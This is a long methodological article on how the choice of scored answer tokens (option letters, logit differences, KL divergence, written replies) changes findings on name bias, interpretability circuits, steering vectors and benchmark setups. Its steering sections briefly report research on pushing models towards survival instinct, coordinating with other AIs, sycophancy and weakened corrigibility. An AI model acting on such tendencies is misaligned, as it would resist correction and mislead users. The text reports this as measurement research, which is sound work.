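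*Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) separates the effect of a name's demographic associations from that of its token count. An and Rudinger sorted 686 first names by race or ethnicity, gender and number of tokens, and inserted them into multiple-choice questions about social situations. For each name and each of 736 words, they recorded the fraction of wrong answers containing that word that the model chose. With "Nichelle" in the question, for example, the model chose 183 of the 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent". The 736 rates make up the name's profile. If a model treated two groups of names alike, their profiles would be indistinguishable, and a program guessing a name's group from its profile would be right about half the time.

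For BERT, a 2018 model fine-tuned on such questions, the program was right almost every time for most pairs of groups. It could tell single-token Black female names from single-token White female names, so the racial difference doesn't depend on the number of tokens. It could also tell single-token Black female names from three-token ones, so the number of tokens has its own effect. RoBERTa and GPT-2 showed the same pattern, but more weakly. Those two models use a different tokenization algorithm, which splits "Nancy", a single token in BERT, into "N" and "ancy".

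The finding of racial bias therefore holds, but its size in an uncontrolled test may be wrong. The effect of token count is harder to interpret. Names split because they are rare, and the groups were not matched on frequency, so part of the effect may come from how rarely a name appeared in the training data. The models are also very old. Tokenizers with far larger vocabularies keep more names whole, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a recent chatbot.

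### How many findings researchers have retested

Only some of these effects are strictly token artifacts. The clearest way to identify one is to keep the prompt and model fixed and change only the scoring. Shen and colleagues did this by comparing option labels with and without a leading space. For models such as Bloomz, which favours the spaced token, the two versions could give different answers to more than half of the survey questions. This is far larger than the effect of the space on MMLU scores, which is about one point, probably because survey options often have similar probabilities and there is no correct answer to keep the model's choice stable. They therefore considered both tokens in their main experiments.

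If the wording, the order of the options or the task changes as well, the model receives different input, and a different answer is ordinary prompt sensitivity, which better handling of tokens would not remove. People's survey answers also shift with the order and wording of questions.

| Finding | What the retest changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities show a model's opinions | Written answers (Wang and colleagues) | Different answer on 13% to 66% of questions for Llama 2 |
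| The same | 100 sampled answers (*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*) | Nearly identical for OLMo-7B |
| The same, for values | Space in the label token (Shen and colleagues) | Different answer on over half of questions for some models |
| Forced choices fit one scale | Labels, wording and language (Mazeika and colleagues); newer models (Zhou and Ackerman) | Held |
| Forced choices reveal what motivates a model | Quality of written work (Zhou and Ackerman) | No detectable effect |
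| A letter predicts a harmful action | Tool call after the letter (Jaipersaud and Creager) | Held in the short protocol |
| Models treat names differently by race | Names with equal token counts (An and Rudinger) | Held |

No one appears to have counted how many alignment findings have been retested with another readout, or how many of those changed. These cases can't be used to estimate either number, because researchers choose to retest findings they already doubt. Only the first three rows isolate the effect of the readout or the token, and their results conflict, apparently because the models differ in how readily they begin a reply with a letter. None of the seven comparisons uses written answers to recalculate the main result of Santurkar and colleagues, the distance between models and the American public, so it is unclear how much of that distance comes from the models' opinions and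 how much from how concentrated their letter probabilities are.

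## Interpretability findings that rest on one answer token

Interpretability researchers often alter a model's activations, the numbers its layers produce as they process text, and measure how the output changes. They usually measure the scores of one or two tokens at one position, so their explanation of the model's behaviour can depend on which tokens they choose.

### Two names and a difference of logits

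Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence about two people. In their main example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The right continuation is " Mary", the indirect object. As their main metric they used the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This is also a difference of log-probabilities. If $z$ is a logit and $Z$ is the sum that the softmax function divides by, then

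$$\log p(\text{Mary}) - \log p(\text{John}) = (z_{\text{Mary}} - \log Z) - (z_{\text{John}} - \log Z) = z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}}$$

Over 100,000 sentences, the mean logit difference was 3.56, so the right name was typically about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of sentences. But its average probability was only 49%, so nearly half of the probability went to tokens other than the two names, which the metric leaves out.

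To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues used a form of activation patching. In this method, researchers run the model on one text, replace one component's output with its output on another text, and then run the rest of the model. If the component carried information that the task needs, the logit difference drops. Here the replacement values came from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. The refined version, path patching, replaces the output only along the direct routes from a head to a chosen later part of the model, which separates the head's own effect from its influence on other heads.

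"Interpretability in the Wild" works backwards from the model's output to find a circuit of 26 attention heads, a set of components that together carry out the task. Some heads detect that a name such as "John" has appeared twice, others turn attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name to the output. Replacing the heads outside the circuit with their average outputs changed the logit difference by 0.46, so the circuit alone recovered 87% of the model's performance.

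That percentage is weaker evidence than it sounds. A smaller circuit, built as a baseline, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, but knocking out further heads showed more easily that it was incomplete than it did for the 26-head circuit. The smaller circuit lacked the heads that push against the right name, whose removal raises the logit difference. It also lacked the backup heads, which take over when the main copying heads fail. Knocking out all the main copying heads lowered the full model's logit difference by only 5%. The 26-head circuit also failed the hardest test. A search for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently found a gap of 3.09, which is also 87% of 3.56.

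The logit difference can stay nearly the same while the probability of the right answer changes. In one control experiment, Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the wrong name once more. The logit difference rose only from 3.55 to 3.64, but the average probability of the right name rose from 49% to 59%. The wrong name's probability was already low, so most of the increase must have come from other tokens.

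### What single-token answers leave out

All the names, places and objects in these sentences are single tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, because a name of three tokens has no single logit for the metric to use. This restriction excludes the rarer names that tokenizers split, and An and Rudinger's results imply that it skews the task towards White and male names.

The circuit therefore explains how the model copies one whole token. If a name spanned several tokens, the model would also have to recognize that the sequence had occurred before, and finish the name after starting it. The same heads might do this, but a task with single-token names can't test whether they do.

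Other standard tasks depend on the tokenizer just as closely. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) lists several. In one, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", and the metric is the total probability of the two-digit endings above 17 minus that of the others. This works because GPT-2 treats "17" as a single token. A model whose tokenizer splits numbers into single digits would need a different task. Another prompt ends in "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", and the metric is the negative log-probability of "ley". This tests whether a model can finish a long name, but not whether it can choose the name, since the prompt already includes "Durs".

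Researchers can score answers that span several tokens by the first token alone. This fails when the two answers being compared share that token. If the tokenizer starts both "South Africa" and "South Korea" with " South", the logit difference is zero in every run, patched or not.

First-token scoring can also fail when the two answers start with different tokens. In a hypothetical example, a model gives " South" a probability of 0.30 and " Kenya", a single token, 0.10. After " South", it gives " Africa" a probability of 0.20. The first token favours South Africa by three to one, but the full name has a probability of only 0.06, so Kenya is more probable. First-token scoring is safe only if each answer's first token nearly always leads to that answer.

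Adding the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each answer avoids this error, but it is more complicated than using the logit difference. The softmax sums cancel at the first position, where both answers follow the same text, but not at later positions, where the texts differ. The researcher also has to trace each component's effect at several positions instead of one.

Metrics based on the next token remain common in new work. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao et al., November 2026) tests a new method for finding circuits on twelve tasks, and defines a task's metric as a number computed from the next-token logits. The models it uses, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, are tiny by current standards.

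### Rerunning circuits with another metric

Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full model and tests one connection at a time, working from the output towards the input. If replacing the signal on a connection changes the metric by less than a set threshold, ACDC permanently removes that connection.

The logit difference has no natural best value, which caused problems for an early version of ACDC. The algorithm was designed to match the full model's logit difference of about 3.55 on the Mary and John task. During one run, the value for the remaining part of the model ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. When the value was above the target, the algorithm discarded components that it would have kept if the value had been below, so the result depended on the order in which it tested the connections.

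Conmy and colleagues preferred the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the full model's probabilities $P$ with the reduced model's probabilities $Q$ over the whole vocabulary:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{t} P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so a reduced model can't overshoot. It also doesn't require the researcher to name a right and a wrong token.

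Suppose a hypothetical full model gives " Mary" a probability of 0.49 and " John" 0.014. A reduced model gives each name a tenth of that and spreads the rest over the other tokens in their original proportions. The logit difference is still 3.56, although the reduced model would seldom write either name, while the KL divergence is about 0.84 nats. KL divergence's sensitivity to the whole distribution can also be a drawback, because a component that only shifts probability between "the" and "her" raises it too, even if that component has nothing to do with choosing a name.

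Using KL divergence as its metric, ACDC found a subgraph for the Mary and John task in which every head belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. On the task about years, it kept 68 of the model's 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had identified manually. Optimizing the logit difference gave worse results on the Mary and John task, but good results on a task about predicting argument names in a Python function's documentation, where KL divergence did poorly. Conmy and colleagues call KL divergence the least flawed metric they tried, but say that results vary too much between tasks to support a general conclusion.

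Zhang and colleagues found some of the same heads without patching activations. Their method computes gradients, which show how a small change to each of the model's parameters would affect its loss on a task. It does this for several paraphrases of each prompt and searches for the directions that the paraphrases share. For GPT-2 small, every head in the top ten slices of the resulting ranking belonged to the known Mary and John circuit.

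The main heads in this circuit therefore don't seem to be an artifact of the logit difference. But these reruns still score the next token in a task with one-token names, so they don't test whether the circuit handles names that span several tokens.

### Patching over several tokens

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) describes two ways to extend patching to longer answers. To Sun's knowledge, "almost all of the mechanistic interpretability literature" deals with tasks whose output is a single token. This is an impression, not a count, but it fits the tasks described above.

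The simpler extension is next-token patching. Let $P$ be the unaltered model, $Q$ the patched one, $x$ the prompt, and $t_1^*, t_2^*$ the tokens of the correct answer. For an answer of two tokens, the metric is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(t_1 \mid x) \,\|\, Q(t_1 \mid x)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(t_2 \mid x, t_1^*) \,\|\, Q(t_2 \mid x, t_1^*)\big)$$

The researcher supplies the correct first token before measuring the second. Joint-token patching compares the probabilities of whole sequences instead. By the chain rule, this keeps the first term above but replaces the second with an average over every first token the unaltered model might write:

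$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(t_1 \mid x) \,\|\, Q(t_1 \mid x)\big) + \sum_{t_1} P(t_1 \mid x)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(t_2 \mid x, t_1) \,\|\, Q(t_2 \mid x, t_1)\big)$$

Suppose the correct answer is "Nichelle", which the tokenizer splits into " Nic" and "helle". The unaltered model starts with " Nic" 60% of the time and with " John" 40% of the time. If a component affects only what the model writes after " John", next-token patching gives it a score of zero, while joint-token patching counts its effect with a weight of 0.4. The joint version describes the model's output better, but the number of possible sequences grows so fast that researchers have to approximate the average over them.

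Sun used next-token patching to measure the importance of each connection in Gemma 2 2B for 64 kinds of addition problem, which differ in how many digits each number has. The important connections differed between problems with a longer first number and problems with a longer second number. The accuracy of the model's written answers also differed, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points when the two lengths were swapped. A model that treated addition as commutative should show neither difference. Sun didn't use the joint version of patching, so the experiments don't show whether it would find different circuits.

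Supplying the correct tokens would cause a larger problem in tests of model editing, in which researchers change a model's weights to install a new fact. Suppose the new answer has three tokens. The edited model gives the first a probability of 0.10, much less than it gives the old answer, and gives each later token 0.99 after the correct earlier tokens. If the tester supplies the earlier tokens and counts how often the model ranks the right token first, the edit scores two out of three. When the model writes its own answer, it produces the new fact about 10% of the time.

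Comparing only the probabilities of the new and old answers can mislead in a different way. An edit that raises the new answer's probability to 0.10 and lowers the old one's to 0.05 passes that comparison, even if the model usually writes something else. Generating text from the edited model would expose both errors.

Factual probes test whether a model can complete a statement such as "The capital of France is". If they accept only one-token answers, they have the same selection problem. Common names are more likely to be single tokens, so the test would favor well-known places and people and probably overstate how accurately the model completes such statements in general. Filtering the questions separately for each tokenizer would also mean testing two models on different questions. A fairer comparison would use only questions whose answers are single tokens in both tokenizers, or score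 the whole answer.

### Steering vectors on letters and in text

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a behaviour, such as agreeing with the user. In a common method, contrastive activation addition, they take pairs of texts that contain the same two-option question but end in different answer letters, one matching the behaviour and one opposing it. If $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the activations at the letter in the $i$-th pair, the steering vector is the average difference:

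$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right)$$

If A and B match the behaviour equally often, the letters should mostly cancel out of the average used to construct $v$. During use, the model's activation $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and direction. Researchers then usually test the vector on more two-option questions by measuring the probability of the matching letter. Both the construction and the test can therefore depend on a single answer token, even though the vector is meant to change what the model writes.

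Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, give an example where the two readouts disagree. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, while a system prompt instructed the model never to let users change it. They then asked it to authorize a change to a more formal tone. Given two lettered options, the model chose "Yes, I authorize this change." Without the options, under the same steering, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorization. The example covers one question with one sampled reply in each format, so it does not show how often the readouts disagree.

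Their larger test used 50 open-ended prompts and compared the likelihoods of continuations that matched or opposed the behaviour. Steering for corrigibility lowered the likelihood of matching texts by 0.01 and of opposing texts by 0.04, on a normalized scale, in the quarter of examples where the unsteered model's preference was weakest. The vector for myopia, a preference for immediate reward, lowered the likelihood of both kinds of text. These results suggest that letter tests overstate the effect of steering. However, GPT-4 wrote the continuations, so the test is a form of answer-text scoring and doesn't measure what the steered model would write.

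Another example from Pres and colleagues counts against relying on a single written reply. They steered the model towards myopia and had it complete a sentence about whether to take a new car now or a better one in a year. The reply was to wait, so the steering seemed to have failed. But "latter", which means waiting, and "immediate" each had a next-token probability of 0.39. Without steering, none of the ten most probable tokens was myopic. The steering had changed the model considerably, and another sample could easily have shown it.

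### A comparison that found agreement

In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) report that scoring answer letters and scoring written replies lead to similar conclusions, but they were asking which way of computing a steering vector works best. They compared four methods on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model and seven behaviours. The letter test measured the probability of the letter that matched the behaviour. In the written test, GPT-4 rated how well replies matched the behaviour from 1 to 10, and the result is the difference in ratings between steering towards the behaviour and steering away from it.

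The mean difference (the formula above) gave the highest letter probability on all seven behaviours. In written text, it ranked first on four and second on the other three, behind a method that takes its direction from a trained classifier.

| Behaviour | Letter probability, steered towards / away (mean difference) | Change in written rating (mean difference) | Change in written rating (classifier) |
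|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 68.9% / 13.9% | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Corrigibility | 85.7% / 24.3% | 2.28 | 7.58 |
| One-boxing | 65.1% / 31.9% | 2.66 | 0.09 |
| Refusal | 87.5% / 23.3% | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Self-awareness | 64.9% / 14.4% | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Survival instinct | 61.7% / 22.1% | 0.89 | 1.46 |
| Wealth seeking | 63.8% / 28.2% | 0.44 | 2.52 |

(One-boxing is one of the two possible choices in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory.)

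The letter and written tests give roughly similar rankings of methods, but they differ on the size of the effects. Refusal has the widest gap in letter probability, 64 points, but its written rating changed by only 0.40. One-boxing has the narrowest gap and the largest change in written rating under the same method. Im and Li also learned new vectors for the written test, from pairs that ended in full answers instead of letters, and could use stronger steering in the letter test. Their results therefore support using letters to rank methods roughly, but don't show that a vector learned and tuned on letters will change written text.

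### Fixed vectors tested on written replies

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, November 2026) comes closer to testing this. It covers seven behaviours and four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5). Raj chose the layer and strength of each intervention by its effect on two-option questions, then fixed these settings. Raj tested settings on written text only if the upper confidence bound on the drop in score on three multiple-choice benchmarks was at most three percentage points.

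Across all the settings that Raj selected, the probability of the intended option shifted by an average of 12.5 points on the questions used for tuning and 12.4 points on new two-option questions. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect.

Raj then had the models write replies to 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours. A language model rated each reply from 0 to 4 and was not told which model had written it or whether steering was on.

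| Behaviour | Steered away | No steering | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | About 2.08 | 1.86 | About 2.08 |

Steering changed sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, as intended in both directions. Steering away from refusal lowered its rating, but steering towards it didn't raise it. Steering in either direction raised the hallucination rating by about the same amount, where hallucination means inventing facts or accepting a false premise.

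New questions alone probably don't explain the failure on hallucination. Raj also applied the same hallucination vectors to 150 two-option questions from TruthfulQA, and seven of the eight combinations of model and direction shifted the probabilities as intended. The effect persisted on new questions when the readout stayed the same, but not when the models wrote replies. The prompts in the two tests also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the readout.

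Some failures can't appear in a two-option score. Raj excluded 12 of the 288 sets of replies because at least one reply in each was still unfinished after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven when it was steered away from refusal and five when it was steered towards hallucination. The table therefore omits some of the worst results for written replies. Another weakness is that Raj didn't check the judge's ratings against human ones.

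Multiple-choice questions also did not measure all of the side effects. The same fixed settings lowered accuracy on GSM8K's written maths problems by 10.2 points on average, but the drop was statistically significant in only 14 of 56 cases. Some of this loss may be specific to maths, which none of the three protected benchmarks was chosen to test.

### When a large logit shift changes few answers

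Even with more carefully chosen answer tokens, scores can shift without the model's answer changing. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) avoids option letters. The metric is the log of the total probability of "Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes", minus the log of the total for the four opposite tokens. Shi steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct along a direction that separates moral questions about rules from moral questions about consequences.

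In questions about rules, steering raised the metric by 2.0 on average for permissible actions, and steering in the opposite direction raised it by 2.9 for prohibited actions. Both shifts were more than one standard deviation, which researchers usually consider large. But overall accuracy rose only from 61.3% to 65.0%, about nine more correct answers on the 240 test questions.

The softmax function explains much of why a direction can raise the logit difference without changing the model's answer. In 59% of the test cases, the model gave "Acceptable" a probability below 0.1. If the "acceptable" tokens have 2% of the total probability on the eight answer tokens, raising the logit difference by 2 increases their share to about 13%, so the model still answers "unacceptable". The logit difference can show that a direction has some influence on the judgment, but the number of changed answers better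 indicates whether a user would notice.

The same limit applies to research on why steering is unreliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) evaluated vectors on 36 two-option datasets and found that steering works more reliably when the activation differences in the training pairs point in similar directions. Checking this alignment takes little compute and could save researchers from trying vectors that are unlikely to work. But the datasets measure success by a choice between two options, so the results don't show whether the check also predicts effects on text the model writes.

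The evidence from reruns is uneven. Reruns of circuit studies changed the metric or the search method but kept the single-token answer, and they found the main heads of the Mary and John circuit again. Reruns of steering studies measured text instead of answer letters. The ranking of methods and the effect on sycophancy mostly held, but the effects on refusal and hallucination did not hold in both directions. None of these studies counts how many interpretability findings have been rerun with a second metric, and a handful of studies designed to examine metrics can't show how common such reruns are.

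## Tests of evaluation setups and the practices they support

Rescoring a result with another readout can show that the result depends on the readout, but it can't show which version to trust. Developers face the same problem when they choose training data by testing small models, because nobody knows the correct ranking in advance. Qian and colleagues therefore judge evaluation setups by properties that any useful measurement should have.

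### Judging a setup without a correct ranking

A setup in their study is a combination of eight choices:

- the number of solved examples (none or five)
- one prompt wording or several
- how to put different tasks on a common scale
- how to average over tasks
- answer text, option letters or the hybrid format
- the length rule
- the metric
- for written answers, whether the model samples its tokens or always takes the most probable one

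One of the metrics is "answer probability", the probability of the correct answer without any comparison to the other options.

The 26 models have 2 billion parameters each and read 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. They share an architecture and differ only in their training data. Qian and colleagues tested 11 checkpoints of each model and rated every setup on three criteria:

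- **Scores rise with training.** This is the rank correlation between the amount of text a model has read and its score, averaged over models.
- **Scores stand clear of chance.** This is the gap between the best final score and the chance level, divided by the typical variation over a model's last five checkpoints.
- **Rankings are stable.** This is the average Kendall's tau between the rankings of the models at neighbouring checkpoints, in the second half of training. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

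Their most striking example ranks six Norwegian models under two setups. Both use five solved examples and the best result from several prompt wordings, but they differ in everything else:

| Choice | Setup A | Setup B |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Answer text | Option letters |
| Length rule | None | Per character |
| Metric | Accuracy | Answer probability |
| Common scale | Chance is 0, a perfect score is 1 | Standard deviations from the task's mean |
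| Averaging | Over task categories | Over tasks |

Kendall's tau between the two final rankings is −0.6, so 12 of the 15 pairs of models swap order. The model trained on the MADLAD-400 web corpus drops from first under setup A to last under setup B. Two models trained on machine-translated text move from the bottom to the top.

Tokenization alone can't have caused this, because five choices changed at once and two of them (the common scale and the averaging) don't involve tokens. The letters probably matter a lot. A small model that guesses among four letters gives the correct one about a quarter of their combined probability, so setup B may mostly rank these models by how readily they produce a letter at all. In Qian and colleagues' own results, letters also rank last among the formats and accuracy ranks last among the metrics. Each setup therefore includes a choice they would advise against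 at this size, and the example doesn't show how often two sensible setups disagree.

### Which choices hold for larger models

Qian and colleagues rated each choice by comparing pairs of setups that differed only in that choice and counting how often each option did better on the criteria. They repeated this with three larger models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, trained on 6 to 15 trillion tokens.

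| Option | Win rate, 2B models | Win rate, larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 93% | 63% |
| Accuracy | 6% | 37% |
| Answer text | 76% | 61% |
| Option letters | 20% | 38% |
| A single prompt wording | 37% | 35% |

Using five solved examples beat using none at both scales, and using several prompt wordings beat using one. Dividing by character count also beat the other length normalizations, though its win rate was only 55% for the small models. Letters and accuracy became much more useful as the models grew, and the hybrid format was best for Norwegian at the larger scale. PMI became less useful, as its win rate on scoring clearly above chance fell from 66% to 17%.

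Three larger models with different training data provide limited evidence for these differences, which Qian and colleagues call suggestive. Across complete setups, the ratings at the two scales correlated at only 0.30 for Norwegian and 0.66 for Finnish. A developer who finds a good setup on small models should probably test it again before relying on it for a large model.

Meeting all three criteria also doesn't establish that a setup measures the right thing, since, as Qian and colleagues note, it could be measuring a narrow skill. Answer probability has an advantage on one criterion because its chance level is set at zero, so even a model that guesses scores above chance. This can't fully explain its lead, since it won 92% of comparisons on each of the other two criteria.

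Their preferred metric, answer probability divided by characters, is also a familiar quantity in another form. If the correct answer $y$ has $c$ characters, then

$$\exp\left(\frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{c}\right) = 2^{-\text{bits per character}}$$

Schaeffer and Koyejo found that bits per byte on the correct answers is a poor guide to accuracy when tokenizers differ. The two results are compatible because the models for each language presumably share a tokenizer, so the tokenizer can't explain the differences between them.

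### Signal and noise

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, arrive at nearly the same metric from a different test. They ask whether the ranking of small models on a benchmark predicts the ranking of larger models trained on the same datasets. For models with scores $m_1, m_2, \dots$ and mean score $\bar{m}$, they define

$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k} |m_j - m_k|}{\bar{m}}, \qquad \text{noise} = \frac{\text{standard deviation over a model's last } n \text{ checkpoints}}{\text{mean over those checkpoints}}$$

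Suppose 25 small models score between 40% and 48%, and one model's score varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 1 point. The 8-point spread then gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 8. If the standard deviation were 4 points, the ratio would be 2 and much of the ranking would be luck. This measure of noise needs no extra training, and it closely tracks the noise from retraining a model with a new random initialization or data order.

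Heineman and colleagues used models of 60 to 750 million parameters to predict the ranking of 1-billion-parameter models trained on 25 datasets. The share of pairs ranked correctly, which they call decision accuracy, correlated at 0.79 with the signal-to-noise ratio, but only weakly with signal or noise alone.

Switching from the usual metric to bits per byte on the correct answers raised the ratio on most benchmarks. The table shows how the switch affected decision accuracy when 150-million-parameter models are used to predict the ranking of the 1-billion-parameter models.

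| Benchmark | Decision accuracy, usual metric | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| Minerva MATH (written solutions) | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| Average of 30 tasks | 77.0% | 83.7% |

Decision accuracy uses the same metric for the small and the large models, so a score of 95% means that bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in larger ones. It doesn't show that the chosen dataset will give the large model the highest accuracy. Switching to bits per byte also made some forecasts worse. When Heineman and colleagues extrapolated from small models to one with 13 billion parameters, the switch raised the error on the reading benchmark SQuAD from 7.6% to 27.8%.

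Averaging a model's score over its last few checkpoints takes less compute and raised decision accuracy on the 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Dropping noisy parts of a benchmark also helped. Using 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects gave a better ratio than the full test and raised decision accuracy by 2.6%. Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may point to bad questions, because 10 of the 20 subjects with frequent labelling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, since about seven would be expected by chance.

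### OLMES and the better of two formats

OLMES, a standard that Gu and colleagues proposed for comparing finished base models, fixes the test questions, the prompt and five hand-picked solved examples whose answers are spread evenly over the labels. It also puts a space before each label in the list of options, so that the label and the answer letter are the same token. Gu and colleagues base this rule on reasoning about tokenizers. In *Mind the Gap*'s test on Llama 3.1 8B, the extra space slightly lowered accuracy when the answer letter also had a space before it.

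The rest of the standard is fairly stable. Gu and colleagues tested five models on three benchmarks, varying the wording, three of the five examples, or both. Averaging over these versions never changed a score by more than 1.4 points.

For answer texts, OLMES assigns each benchmark a length rule. It then scores every model with both answer text and letters and reports the higher result, shown in bold for two models:

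| Benchmark | Length rule for answer text | Llama 2 7B, text | Llama 2 7B, letters | Llama 3 8B, text | Llama 3 8B, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | PMI | **54.2** | 52.6 | 57.1 | **79.3** |
| CommonsenseQA | PMI | **74.2** | 59.2 | 69.9 | **73.9** |
| OpenBookQA | PMI | **57.8** | 54.8 | 56.2 | **77.2** |
| ARC-Easy | Per character | **84.0** | 70.6 | 86.6 | **92.4** |
| HellaSwag | Per character | **78.9** | 41.4 | **81.8** | 63.8 |
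| MMLU | Per character | 44.4 | **46.2** | 51.1 | **66.6** |
| PIQA | Per character | **77.5** | 63.2 | **81.6** | 77.3 |
| Social IQA | Per character | **59.6** | 58.7 | 62.6 | **70.2** |
| BoolQ | None | **86.1** | 57.5 | **87.5** | 84.8 |
| WinoGrande | None | **71.7** | 52.4 | **76.2** | 61.6 |

Gu and colleagues justify the rule with the training history of OLMo 7B. The model's letter score on MMLU stayed at chance until it had been trained on about 400 billion tokens, while its answer-text score was already rising. The letter score later overtook the answer-text score and kept climbing. Using only one format would therefore underestimate the model either early or late in training.

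Taking the higher score assumes that a format can understate what a model knows but not overstate it. Failing to understand a format lowers a model's score, but a preference for one answer position can raise it. In HaluEval, a test of telling correct answers from hallucinated ones, the released files always list the correct answer first. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested a model with 135 million parameters on HaluEval. It scored 97.5% with answer letters in the released order, 0.5% with the order reversed and 47.6% with answer text. Taking the higher score would report 97.5% for a model that is guessing. Gu and colleagues point out that their own benchmarks spread the correct answers over the labels, which protects OLMES from this failure but doesn't protect anyone who applies the rule to another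 benchmark.

The higher score may also come from a different kind of test. *Models Know Models Best* reports that, averaged over 22 models given no solved examples, scoring answer letters gave accuracy 36.3 points higher than scoring answer text on ARC-Challenge, but 36.4 points lower on HellaSwag. ARC questions often require comparing the options, while HellaSwag rewards endings that read naturally.

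Comparisons between models are even harder to interpret. On CommonsenseQA, OLMES reports 74.2% for Llama 2 7B, scored on answer text, and 73.9% for Llama 3 8B, scored on answer letters. When both models are scored the same way, Llama 2 leads by 4.3 points on answer text, but Llama 3 leads by 14.7 points on letters. OLMES already requires both measurements, so both could be published without further evaluation.

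Even without these problems, picking the highest of several scores inflates the result. Qian and colleagues found that after 2 billion tokens of training, when the models can have known very little, the best of several prompt wordings scored 3.0 points above the average accuracy across wordings.

### What a second readout can reveal

Abbas and colleagues studied quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's parameters with fewer bits. They compared eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters before and after quantization, using the same questions. For one model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the effect of 4-bit storage on HaluEval accuracy depends entirely on the scoring:

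| Scoring | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Answer text, average log-probability | +9.8 |
| Answer text, plain sum | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Letters, released order | −13.6 |
| Letters, average of two orders | −7.3 |

Across 64 comparisons, changes measured with answer text and changes measured with answer letters correlated at only 0.10, while noise alone would have limited the correlation to about 0.77. Rotating the options through every position raised the correlation only to 0.13, so position preference isn't the full explanation. Several of these tiny models can't use the letter format at all, and the two measurements may well disagree less for larger models.

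Abbas and colleagues also explain that a measurement error that is equally large before and after a change can make the effect look smaller, but only an error that differs between the two measurements can create or reverse an effect. Suppose a model refuses 60% of harmful requests both before and after quantization, but a program that searches for refusal phrases recognizes 80% of the refusals before and only 70% after, because the model's wording has shifted. The measured refusal rate falls from 48% to 42% even though the model refuses just as often. For the same reason, it is better to compare models that share a tokenizer, though a shared tokenizer doesn't guarantee equal errors.

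Reading a sample of replies can expose such failures with little effort. Abbas and colleagues found that one model family's refusals contained a curly apostrophe, which their list of phrases didn't match. Other refusals began after the first 200 characters, and the program searched no further than that. Fixing both problems raised the share of refusals detected in a hand-labelled sample from 33% to 80%. They had deliberately included many of these failures in the sample, so the usual gain would be smaller.

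### Reporting practices

Some methods, such as Oostermeijer's length correction or exact conversion to bytes, fix the score. The practices below instead help readers notice when a result depends on the scoring.

| Practice | Error it addresses | Cost | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the exact scored strings and token IDs | Comparing scores from different readouts; unnoticed changes of answer token | Almost none | Strong evidence that these details change scores, mostly from case reports and paired tests |
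| Report the total probability on the options | Rescaled scores when the model was about to write something else | Almost none for letters | Moderate; a low total sometimes leaves the ranking useful |
| Show a second readout | Conclusions that hold under only one scoring rule | About one run per answer text | Strong for small and base models; it doesn't show which readout is right |
| Use one tokenizer for all models | Score differences caused by how the text is split | High, because it requires training the models | Strong for comparisons of loss; impossible for released models |
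| Check a sample of written answers | Hidden refusals, mismatched first tokens and faulty extraction | A few hundred replies and some hours of reading | Strong for older chatbots, less tested on recent ones |

Publishing the strings is the easiest practice to adopt. Biderman and colleagues recommend releasing the evaluation code and full prompts, and their harness can save the result for every question. A drawback is that people can train models to match the published format. They report that some did this for the Open LLM Leaderboard, matching its exact format down to the separator tokens. A second readout should make such tuning easier to spot.

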